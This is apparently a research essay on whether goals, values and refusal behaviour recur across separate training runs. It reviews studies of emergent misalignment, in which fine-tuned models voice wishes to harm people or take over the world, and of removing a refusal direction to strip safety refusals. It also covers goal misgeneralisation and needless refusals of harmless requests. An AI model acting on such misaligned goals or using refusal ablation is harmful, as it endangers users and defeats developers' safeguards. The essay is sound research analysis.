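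Zhong and colleagues found plenty of variation among transformers trained on modular addition. Of their one-layer models that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles. In models with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The cutoff for a clean circle was strict, so some of the other models may have narrowly missed it. But some had arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, so a model can do the task without the standard form of either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

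Induction heads come closer to being necessary. The theorem about one-layer transformers shows that a transformer with small layers needs at least two of them to copy from arbitrary places in a long text. It doesn't show that those layers must contain a previous-token head and an induction head, and nobody seems to have proved that they must.

The same architecture might never form induction heads if it were trained on different data. Suppose every training text is a block of 20 random tokens repeated over and over. The next token is then always the one 19 positions back, so a single head that attends to that position can predict every repeated token. It needs no previous-token head and compares no tokens. The same head would fail on ordinary text, where repetitions come at varying distances. Induction heads therefore recur across runs partly because of what people write.

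## Whether separate runs learn the same goals and values

Training on ordinary text rewards copying in every run, but training data often gives a model much less guidance about which of two outcomes to favour in a new situation. Nobody can yet read a goal directly from a network's weights, so researchers infer goals from the model's choices. For experimental purposes, a model has a goal if it consistently favours one outcome in situations that training left open and is still competent enough to bring that outcome about. The same test works for values, such as a lean towards one group's opinions.

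A model that fails in a new setting may have stopped working properly, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. A cleaning robot that drives into the walls of an unfamiliar house has stopped working, while one that efficiently throws away the owner's medicine is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Researchers call the second kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. It can happen even when the reward was right, because two goals may earn the same reward in training and lead to different behaviour only later. For example, an agent trained to collect coins may ignore them once someone moves them, yet still dodge enemies and travel efficiently to certain places.

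### A yellow line or a yellow gem

Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It reliably went to the gem, as if it had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why.

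They first removed some accidental differences between the objects. The agent sees a shrunken picture of the maze, and the shrinking had made lines invisible about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Their version uses objects in pure colours and small mazes without dead ends. A run took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could do 100 runs that differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes.

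Every agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured ability by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. They measured preference by how often an agent reached a particular object first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so 80% counts as a full preference.

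When 100 agents could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents went for the line, others went for the gem, and most were as capable as before. A developer who wanted agents that seek lines would have succeeded with some seeds and failed with others.

This happens because the agents receive colour as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so the yellow line was visible in two grids during training, and an agent could learn to find it in either. The table shows what each grid contains when the background is black.

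| Grid the agent relies on | Yellow line (training) | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Green | Visible | Visible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the red grid can detect only the gem when it is shown a green line and a yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both, and the line looks to it exactly like the one from training. This second agent goes to the line and seems to care about shape, but it differs from the first in the grid it happened to use.

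If this is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds, and the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second. That is good support for the explanation, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

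They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested each one on 11 pairs of objects. Only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who had trained a few dozen agents would probably have missed this preference. The researchers found it by searching 22 measurements per agent, and a search that wide is likely to turn up something unique. Still, this agent's training differed from the others' only in the seed.

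Ramanauskas and Şimşek question how far their results apply to large models. Real images rarely contain pure colours, and the mazes may have been too simple for agents to learn a general idea such as shape. They expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape. They also say that nobody could afford to repeat such an experiment on a frontier model, but they cite a set of 25 language models as evidence that seeds might still matter in larger systems.

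### Gender bias in 25 copies of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. They then trained five small classifiers on top of each copy to identify whom a pronoun refers to, keeping BERT's own weights fixed. The test sentences mention 60 occupations, with male, female and neutral pronouns. As in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with BERT, the bias score is a correlation with the actual gender balance in each occupation, so a model that ignored gender would score about zero.

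Accuracy was nearly the same for every pretraining seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of the spread came from the classifiers, and much of it came from the pretraining seed. So every copy learned some of the stereotype, but how much it learned depended heavily on chance.

A remedy for the bias had a more consistent effect across seeds. Sellam and colleagues continued to pretrain each copy on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The bias score fell for most seeds, and the average went from 0.42 to 0.26. They could establish this because they compared each model with its own earlier version. The average improvement of 0.16 is much smaller than the spread of 0.6 between seeds, so a developer who compared a treated model from one seed with an untreated model from another could easily have concluded that the remedy increased the bias.

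### What reward models disagree about

Chatbots get some of their values from a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers during reinforcement learning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model with five random seeds and fine-tuned each copy with five more, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On new examples of the kind they were trained on, their accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

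The reward models agreed much less when they had to pick the best of 16 answers. Two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half of the time, at every size up to 3 billion weights, on both summaries and helpful replies. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time. Reward models with the same pretraining seed tended to share errors and gave each other's winners higher scores than reward models with other seeds did. Disagreement grew when reinforcement learning trained a model to score highly with one of the reward models, because its answers became less like those that all the reward models had been trained on.

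Combining the scores of five reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining seeds. But all five reward models shared some faults. Models trained on the combined scores still wrote summaries that were too long when the goal was quality and too short when it was accuracy, and they gave formulaic replies when the goal was helpfulness. Changing the pretraining seed doesn't remove faults like these, which probably come from the preference data.

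Reward models can disagree even when they share the same pretraining. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that used the same frozen base model and differed only in the small scoring part on top. Their scores for the same answers still varied substantially, and not just because some models scored everything higher.

The choice of base model has a more systematic effect. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then ranked the answers by score. Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher and words about love and relationships lower.

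The formula for the optimal policy in reinforcement learning can help trace this difference to its origin. Solving it for the reward gives, for any two models, the reward that would turn the first into the second. An answer's reward is higher the more likely the second model is to give it compared with the first. Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, giving more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. The base models, which had no post-training, showed the same split between achievement and relationships, so the difference seems to begin in pretraining.

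They also trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and two public reward models trained by another method still had a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

Christian and colleagues point out that this difference isn't arbitrary, as one produced by a random seed would be. It holds across many model sizes within each family, which suggests that something in the two companies' recipes causes it. The models in a family may not be fully independent, though, since developers sometimes train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

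### Opinions added in post-training

Developers can also use post-training to deliberately give a model opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 8 billion weights on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. The training data mixed the two groups' answers, and the models ended up more one-sided than the data. When 60% of the answers in the mixture were Democratic, one Llama model agreed with Democrats on 72% of the questions where it sided with either group.

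Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with three post-training seeds, and the exaggeration appeared each time. The share of Democratic answers typically varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and training method. These figures are for questions that the training data covered, and each model's runs started from the same base model. Those conditions are about as favourable to agreement as one could design.

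Models with the same measured opinion can differ in how easily a prompt changes it. In one test, a prompt designed to override the model's preference flipped 10% of answers in Llama models that began leaning Republican only in the second stage of training, but 2% in models that had leaned that way since the first.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's values unintentionally. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, and some replies expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

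Fine-tuning a model on insecure code is a good test of whether values recur across runs, because the training examples are equally consistent with a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise decent and with one that is malicious in general. If chance decided between the two, some random seeds would produce the first kind of model and others the second.

GPT-4o showed no such split. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) created wrong answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset with three seeds. Training on bad advice in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice didn't. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

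To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's vectors caused misalignment, and subtracting that direction from the fine-tuned models' vectors suppressed the misalignment. They think the model learned to represent malicious characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice activates this representation. Strengthening one existing feature probably makes bad answers more likely across all the training examples at once, so the optimiser would easily find this change from any seed.

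### Twelve open models and two seeds

The effect is less dependable elsewhere. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion weights, once on insecure code and once on secure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions, the speaker ended the friendship after the model was trained on secure code, and threatened the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code.

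The size of the effect is the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's. The table shows the five models with a statistically significant effect for at least one seed, and an asterisk marks each significant result.

| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
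| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect on both seeds. Three others showed it on only one seed, but this is thin evidence that the effect depends on the run. All three scored above zero on both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B just missed significance on its first seed ($p = 0.051$, against a cutoff of 0.05). For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the reported p-values imply such a wide margin of error that the 0.95 gap between its two seeds could easily be noise. It would take more seeds to tell whether the effect depends on the run in these three models.

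The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity when GPT-4o was included. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this correlation is based on 13 models and might be due to the largest ones or to differences between model families.

They also found that the misalignment usually came late in training. For each affected run, they looked for the last checkpoint where the insecure and secure versions didn't differ significantly. By then the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, so stopping there would have kept most of the skill without the broad misbehaviour. But the right time to stop varied with the seed. In Qwen3-235B it was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, when the model had learned only 75% of the task. The early checkpoints may also have had some misalignment that was too small for the test to detect.

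When models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. The misalignment also appeared much earlier, and stopping training in time to avoid it always left more than a tenth of the task unlearned. The test explains some of this, since its questions about harm overlap with advice that endangers patients. Still, the models came from four families with different pretraining, so the result is stronger evidence that misalignment recurs than extra fine-tuning seeds on one model would be.

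### Looking for a narrower solution

If training could just as easily have produced a model that gives bad advice in one field and behaves well otherwise, some change to the procedure should produce it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training. They looked for any run that fit the financial data at least as well as another but behaved better in general. The differences they found shrank as they asked the models more questions, so those differences were mostly noise.

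This suggests that the broad solution doesn't depend on one particular path through training. But Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule rather than the seed, on one model and one dataset, and the runs may all have stayed in the same loss basin. A narrow solution also exists, though Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was easier to reach and more stable, as we would expect of a property that recurs across runs.

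Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell. This can be consistent with the late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein saw, because the loss can keep falling after a model has mastered the skill, as the model assigns higher probability to its answers.

Small details of the training data can also affect what a model learns. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They did reproduce the original misalignment, so their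 result casts more doubt on how easily it can be reversed than on whether it occurs. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred harmless examples realigned GPT-4o, a result worth checking for the same problem.

How often a model counts as misaligned also depends on the questions asked, the judge that scores the answers and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues' model misbehaved 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting answers, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in eight open models. They found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so two runs that both count as misaligned could have little in common.

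There is some evidence that separate runs can produce misalignment through a common mechanism inside the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one pushed the model's vectors in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If the top fives had been random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been less than 1 in 1,000, although some heads were probably more likely to rank highly from the start.

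Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the original model's heads. Misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% in the medical version, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers made much less difference. The test used only nine prompts, and all three versions inherited their heads from one starting model. In a separately pretrained model, different heads might do the same job, as happened with copying in the four small models that Wang, Baker and colleagues compared. The experiment also shows that a model with far fewer than 200 billion weights can become badly misaligned, so the size threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein observed seems to apply to fine-tuning on insecure code rather than to fine-tuning in general.

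### Which values recur

| Goal or value | What differed between runs | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring a yellow gem to a green line | Seed of the whole run | Run-dependent |
| How strongly BERT relies on gender stereotypes | Pretraining and classifier seeds | Run-dependent |
| A reward model's favourite among 16 answers | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Run-dependent |
| Faults that all the reward models share, such as a taste for formulaic replies | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Recurrent |
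| Exaggerating the majority opinion in the data | Post-training seed | Recurrent |
| Broad misalignment after bad advice | Fine-tuning seed or base model | Recurrent |
| Broad misalignment after insecure code | Fine-tuning seed | Recurrent in GPT-4o and probably in two large open models, unclear in three others |

Separate runs seem to learn the same value when the data favor that value in every run, or when pretraining has already produced a representation of it that fine-tuning can strengthen. Chance has more influence when several goals or values fit the data equally well, and over how strong a tendency becomes.

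Findings that a trait recurs across runs are less certain than findings that it varies. If a trait appears with all three seeds tested, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only that more than 63% of runs would lack it. The case for emergent misalignment therefore depends on its appearing across many datasets and models. Most of these experiments also repeated only the last stage of training. Nobody seems to have pretrained one large model several times with different seeds and then fine-tuned each resulting model on the same bad advice, which would show whether the pretraining seed affects how easily a model becomes misaligned.

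## Refusal in language models trained alike

Chang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on refusal, though only with small models. They compared models that differed in their pretraining run, their post-training run or both. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models that includes three full pretraining runs, each with a different seed, on each of 25 datasets. The datasets differ in the source of their text and how strictly it was filtered. The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models with a billion weights each.

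### Measuring whether two models refuse the same prompts

Each model answered 3,212 disguised harmful requests 20 times each at temperature 1. WildGuard, a language model built to detect refusals, labelled every answer as a refusal or not. Each model therefore has 3,212 refusal rates, one per request, and two models' rates correlate if they refuse the same requests.

Even two identical copies of a model wouldn't correlate perfectly, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. For a prompt that a model refuses half of the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Chang and colleagues remove this noise with a formula from 1904:

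$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

Here $r$ is the raw correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho$ is a model's reliability, the expected correlation between two separate sets of 20 answers from that model. The estimate of $\rho$ comes from the correlation $h$ between the rates from a model's odd-numbered answers and those from its even-numbered ones. The reliability of the full set is $2h/(1+h)$, so an $h$ of 0.896 gives a reliability of 0.945. In one group of twelve models with reliabilities near that value, models that shared a base model had a raw correlation of 0.930, which the correction raises to 0.984.

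| What the two models share | Pairs | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 75 | 0.984 |
| The pretraining dataset, but not the run | 300 | 0.811 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the dataset lowered it by another 0.032. For all 25 datasets, pairs with a shared base model were the most similar, followed by pairs from different runs on the same dataset, then pairs from different datasets. The least similar pair with a shared base model (0.966) still had a higher correlation than any pair from different runs.

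The dataset had a small effect partly because all 25 datasets in the comparison draw heavily on web text. One contained only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Models trained on it from different runs correlated at 0.794 with each other but at only 0.647 with models trained on the other datasets, so for data this unusual, the dataset mattered almost as much as the run.

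A correlation of 0.811 is also far from zero. Chang and colleagues tested other models on the tenth of the prompts that one model refused least often. Models from another run on the same dataset failed to refuse these prompts 93% as often as the first model did. One model's weak spots are therefore a good rough guide to another run's, but less reliable for any single prompt. When a model failed to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, the other model with the same base did too in 75% of cases, and a model from another run on the same data did in 61%.

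Few of these refusals occur in every run by the same standard of nine times in ten. Two models with the same base both refused 13.9% of the prompts that reliably. All six models trained on one dataset did so for 6.1%, and all 75 models in a group with one from each pretraining run did so for 0.6%, or about 20 prompts. The share falls partly because a larger group is more likely to contain an exception, and an exception wouldn't by itself stop a refusal from being recurrent. But for most of the disguised requests, one model's reliable refusal is poor evidence that every other run would refuse as reliably.

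### How often a model refuses

How often a model refuses is separate from which prompts it refuses. Suppose a model refuses three prompts 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. A second model that refuses them 0%, 40% and 80% of the time is less safe, yet its refusal rates correlate perfectly with the first model's. A third model that refuses them 90%, 50% and 10% of the time has the same average rate as the first, but the correlation between their rates is −1.

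Chang and colleagues also split the variation in the models' average refusal rates by source. The pretraining dataset explained 49% of it, the base model within a dataset 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. So the pretraining data seems to matter much more for how often a model refuses than for which prompts it refuses.

I would not put much weight on the exact shares. The 95% interval is 12% to 70% for the dataset's share and 16% to 59% for the base model's. The order of the shares also changes with the judge and the prompts, as the table shows.

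| Prompts and judge | Dataset | Base model | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests, WildGuard | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Disguised harmful requests, second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

The pretraining run seems to matter most for needless refusals, shown in the last row. The first row includes a correction for WildGuard's errors, but the shares are almost the same without it.

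### Three runs from one seed

The runs in all of these comparisons used different seeds. To separate the effect of the seed from other variation between runs, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. They didn't control GPU rounding, which varies between executions.

That was enough to produce different models. In a short test of the same setup, the weights of two runs differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of full training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

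After post-training, models from different runs of this one seed correlated at 0.844 on average. The matching figures for the same dataset were 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model, so sharing a seed closed only about 18% of the gap. Even this small advantage is uncertain, because there were only three runs of each sort and the order was reversed on harmless prompts (0.819 for runs that shared the seed and 0.851 for runs that didn't).

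Two more runs combined the starting weights from one seed with the data order from another. Pairs of models that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. Coming from the same pretraining run seems to be what makes two models refuse the same prompts.

### Identifying a run by its refusals

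A model's pattern of refusals is distinctive enough to identify its base model. For each of the 75 base models, Chang and colleagues compared the refusals of the version with the second post-training seed to those of all 75 versions with the first seed. The closest match had the same base model every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

The dataset was much harder to identify. Comparing models from an unfamiliar run with the average pattern for each dataset, using nearly all of the prompts, identified the right dataset for 24 of 50 models, whereas guessing would have identified two.

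The fingerprint depends on keeping the post-training data the same. In a further test, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with an equal number from other public collections. Two models with the same base but different safety examples correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for two pretraining runs with the same safety examples. By WildGuard's count, the new models failed to refuse 25% of the time instead of 49%. Fifty prompts identified the run only 14% of the time. The full set still identified all 12 models tested, but by thin margins.

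Nearly all of this drop came from prompts in one public collection, and the safety examples that were replaced had included that collection's training data. For the remaining prompts, the correlation was 0.821. So the safety data can matter more than the pretraining run, at least for requests that resemble its examples. Among models that all learned from the new safety data, the original pattern returned, with a correlation of 0.966 between models that shared a base model and 0.788 between models from different runs.

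A base model's traits survive post-training partly because the optimum of KL-penalised training depends on the starting model. That is only part of an explanation here, because these models learned to refuse in the supervised stage, which has no such penalty.

### How different runs represent refusal

Chang and colleagues also looked for the differences inside the networks. They followed earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in a model's internal vectors largely controls refusal. One finds this direction by subtracting the model's average vector over a set of harmless instructions from its average over a set of harmful ones.

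Models that shared a base model had almost the same refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.947, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. For models from different runs, the average was −0.021, and every pair was within 0.046 of zero. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so knowing the direction in one run does not help find it in another.

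As expected, when the researchers removed a model's own refusal direction from its weights, the share of plain harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 26% to 94% on average. Removing a different run's direction from the model had almost no effect. But removing that direction had 90% of the effect of removing the model's own, on average, when the researchers first rotated it using a map fitted to the two models' vectors for the same texts.

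This fits McCann's finding that a rotation accounts for a good part of the difference between runs, but it doesn't show that the two runs have the same feature. About half of the vectors used to fit the map came from chat-formatting tokens that are the same in every prompt. Rotated directions closer to the target model's own direction also didn't reliably work better than those further from it.

A second experiment bears more directly on why runs refuse different prompts. A prompt's *projection* is a single number that measures how far its vector extends along the refusal direction. Increasing it on every prompt made a model refuse more, and decreasing it made the model refuse less. Chang and colleagues then edited a model, $M$, while it was writing its answers, so that its projection on each prompt matched that of a model from another run, $O$. The projections were on a common scale, in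 standard deviations from each model's average. The effect of the edit is

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M',O)-r(M,O)}{r(M,M_2)-r(M,O)},$$

where $M'$ is the edited model and $M_2$ is another model with the same base as $M$. A closure of 1 would mean that the edited model agreed with the other run as closely as two models with one base agree.

In a typical pair, the edit raised the correlation from about 0.82 to 0.90, closing about half the gap to the 0.98 measured for a shared base model. The average fraction closed over 12 pairs was 0.492. When the researchers assigned the other run's numbers to the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less than before the edit, so the improvement depends on matching each number to its prompt.

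About half of the disagreement between runs therefore seems to come from how strongly each prompt activates refusal, and the other half is unexplained. The same edit at an earlier layer and position had almost no effect. All 12 pairs came from one pretraining dataset.

### An imperfect judge and small models

WildGuard misses many refusals. It classified 52.8% of the answers to the disguised requests as non-refusals, but the share estimated from human labels is 27.8%. It rarely mistakes a non-refusal for a refusal.

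These errors could have produced the main result. Models with the same base write very similar answers, so WildGuard might mislabel their answers in the same way and make the models look more alike than they are. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each answer or how WildGuard had labelled it. By their labels, models with a shared base correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. These figures are lower than the others because they come from three answers per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

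The difference of 0.156 is smaller than the 0.203 calculated from WildGuard's labels for the same answers, and its 95% interval is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294. The two researchers agreed only moderately about what counts as a refusal ($\kappa = 0.65$), but the difference was positive using either researcher's labels alone. So the effect is probably real, but WildGuard's labels may overstate its size.

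A more serious limit is that all the models belong to one family and have at most a billion weights. The gap between sharing a base model and sharing only a dataset was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. Results at these three sizes are weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger. Post-training also included no reinforcement learning, which is a large part of how today's leading models are trained.

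### Equal scores before preference optimisation

Chang and colleagues found differences that an average refusal rate would hide. Other hidden differences may show only when training continues. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what had come before. The text in this final window was different for each copy:

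- ordinary web text
- web text chosen by a different filter
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text
- prose about how AI systems should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts

All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse. At that point they had similar scores for refusal, general ability and following instructions. The web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%.

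Both models then went through identical preference optimisation on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen to make them more helpful. Refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text model and by 24.0 in the safety-text model, although the training was not intended to reduce it. The safety-text model had refused slightly less than the web-text model before this stage but now refused more, at about 64% compared with 57%.

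Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues trained the same two models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. The training lowered refusal by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model.

In another test, refusal fell less when the safety text came last in training. Two models were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Across three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell by an average of 21 points in the model that ended with safety text and 36 points in the one that ended with web text.

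The effect faded when the final window was a smaller part of pretraining. With a fork at 49 billion tokens, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal on the full set of test prompts. At 504 billion tokens it preserved 3.0 points, which could easily be noise given the standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds. At 4 trillion tokens, when the window was about 0.01% of the training so far, the effect was essentially gone. A window of only 5 million tokens at the early fork also did almost nothing. Today's large models train on trillions of tokens, so a developer would probably need far more than 500 million tokens of such text for the same protection.

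It isn't clear that the safety content itself was responsible. After preference optimisation, the model trained on educational text was statistically indistinguishable from the safety-text model, and training on prose about how AI should behave gave little consistent protection. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on tests of general ability. It seems to have kept a broad tendency to refuse rather than a better sense of when to refuse.

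Lu and colleagues found no clear mechanism for the difference in refusal. In the one pair of runs they checked, preference optimisation had changed both models' weights by almost exactly the same amount. Their test may have been too coarse to detect a difference that existed before preference optimisation. They measured refusal at temperature 0, where a model with a 55% chance of refusing a prompt and one with a 95% chance can both refuse every time. Suppose preference optimisation then multiplies the odds of complying by five in both models. The first model's chance of refusing falls to 20% and the second's to 79%, so at temperature 0 the first now complies and the second still refuses. Sampling many answers from each model before preference optimisation would show whether they already differed.

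### Five fine-tunings of one model

The same model can respond differently to the same further training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two datasets of ordinary instructions and answers that contained no safety-related questions. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests.

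Every one of these combinations made the model comply with more unsafe requests, so the loss of safety seems to recur with these recipes, though its size varied. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, one version of the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. Some of that gap may be due to sampling, since Fraser and colleagues also got different scores when they repeated the test on the same unchanged model.

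The content of the training data mattered more than the seed. Fine-tuning the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions reduced its safety much less. GPT-4o-mini even became safer after fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service, perhaps because OpenAI adds safeguards there.

Two models with matching test scores may therefore respond differently to further training, because of chance in the new training or pretraining differences that the tests didn't measure.

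## When evidence about one model applies to another

A developer with a new model usually relies partly on what it learned from earlier ones. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Model A has property P.
2. Models A and B share feature F.
3. Every model with feature F has property P.

It follows that B has P. The argument is valid, so if B lacks P, at least one premise is false. The third premise is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to leave it unstated. For example, "B is the next version of A" names a shared feature but gives no reason to think that feature determines P.

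### What the two models must share

| Kind of property | What A and B must share | What defeats the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural guarantee | The architecture, correctly implemented | A changed architecture, or a tool that adds what the architecture lacked |
| Objective-entailed | The objective and training distribution, with both models close to the optimum | Training that stops short of the optimum, a later stage with another objective, or unfamiliar prompts |
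| Recurrent | The recipe | A change to the recipe |
| Run-dependent | The weights, or the part of the run that settled the property | A rerun of the same recipe |

For an architectural guarantee, the third premise is a theorem. For example, one can prove a bound on serial depth before training either model. The theorem does not apply to model B if B has extra loops or a memory tool, however well model A did in its tests.

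Calibration, an objective-entailed property, carries over between well-trained base models, but not to a chatbot whose last stage of training had a different objective.

For a recurrent property, the third premise weakens to "nearly every model from this recipe has P", and the conclusion weakens to "B probably has P". Tests of A are now also evidence for the third premise, but if A is the only run that anyone has tested, that evidence is a sample of one. Someone also has to judge which changes to the recipe matter, which is hard to do without testing them. Chang and colleagues found that swapping one public set of safety examples for another had a larger effect on which requests a model refused than a new pretraining run did.

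Evidence about a run-dependent property of model A generally applies to model B only if they are the same network. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model under two names, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a finding about the weights of one applies to the other. But Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so a test in which Fable blocks a request for malicious code doesn't show that Mythos would block it.

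### What a number of runs can rule out

When $n$ independent runs of a recipe all pass a test, setting $(1-f)^n$ to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $f$, the share of runs that would fail it:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs tested, with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
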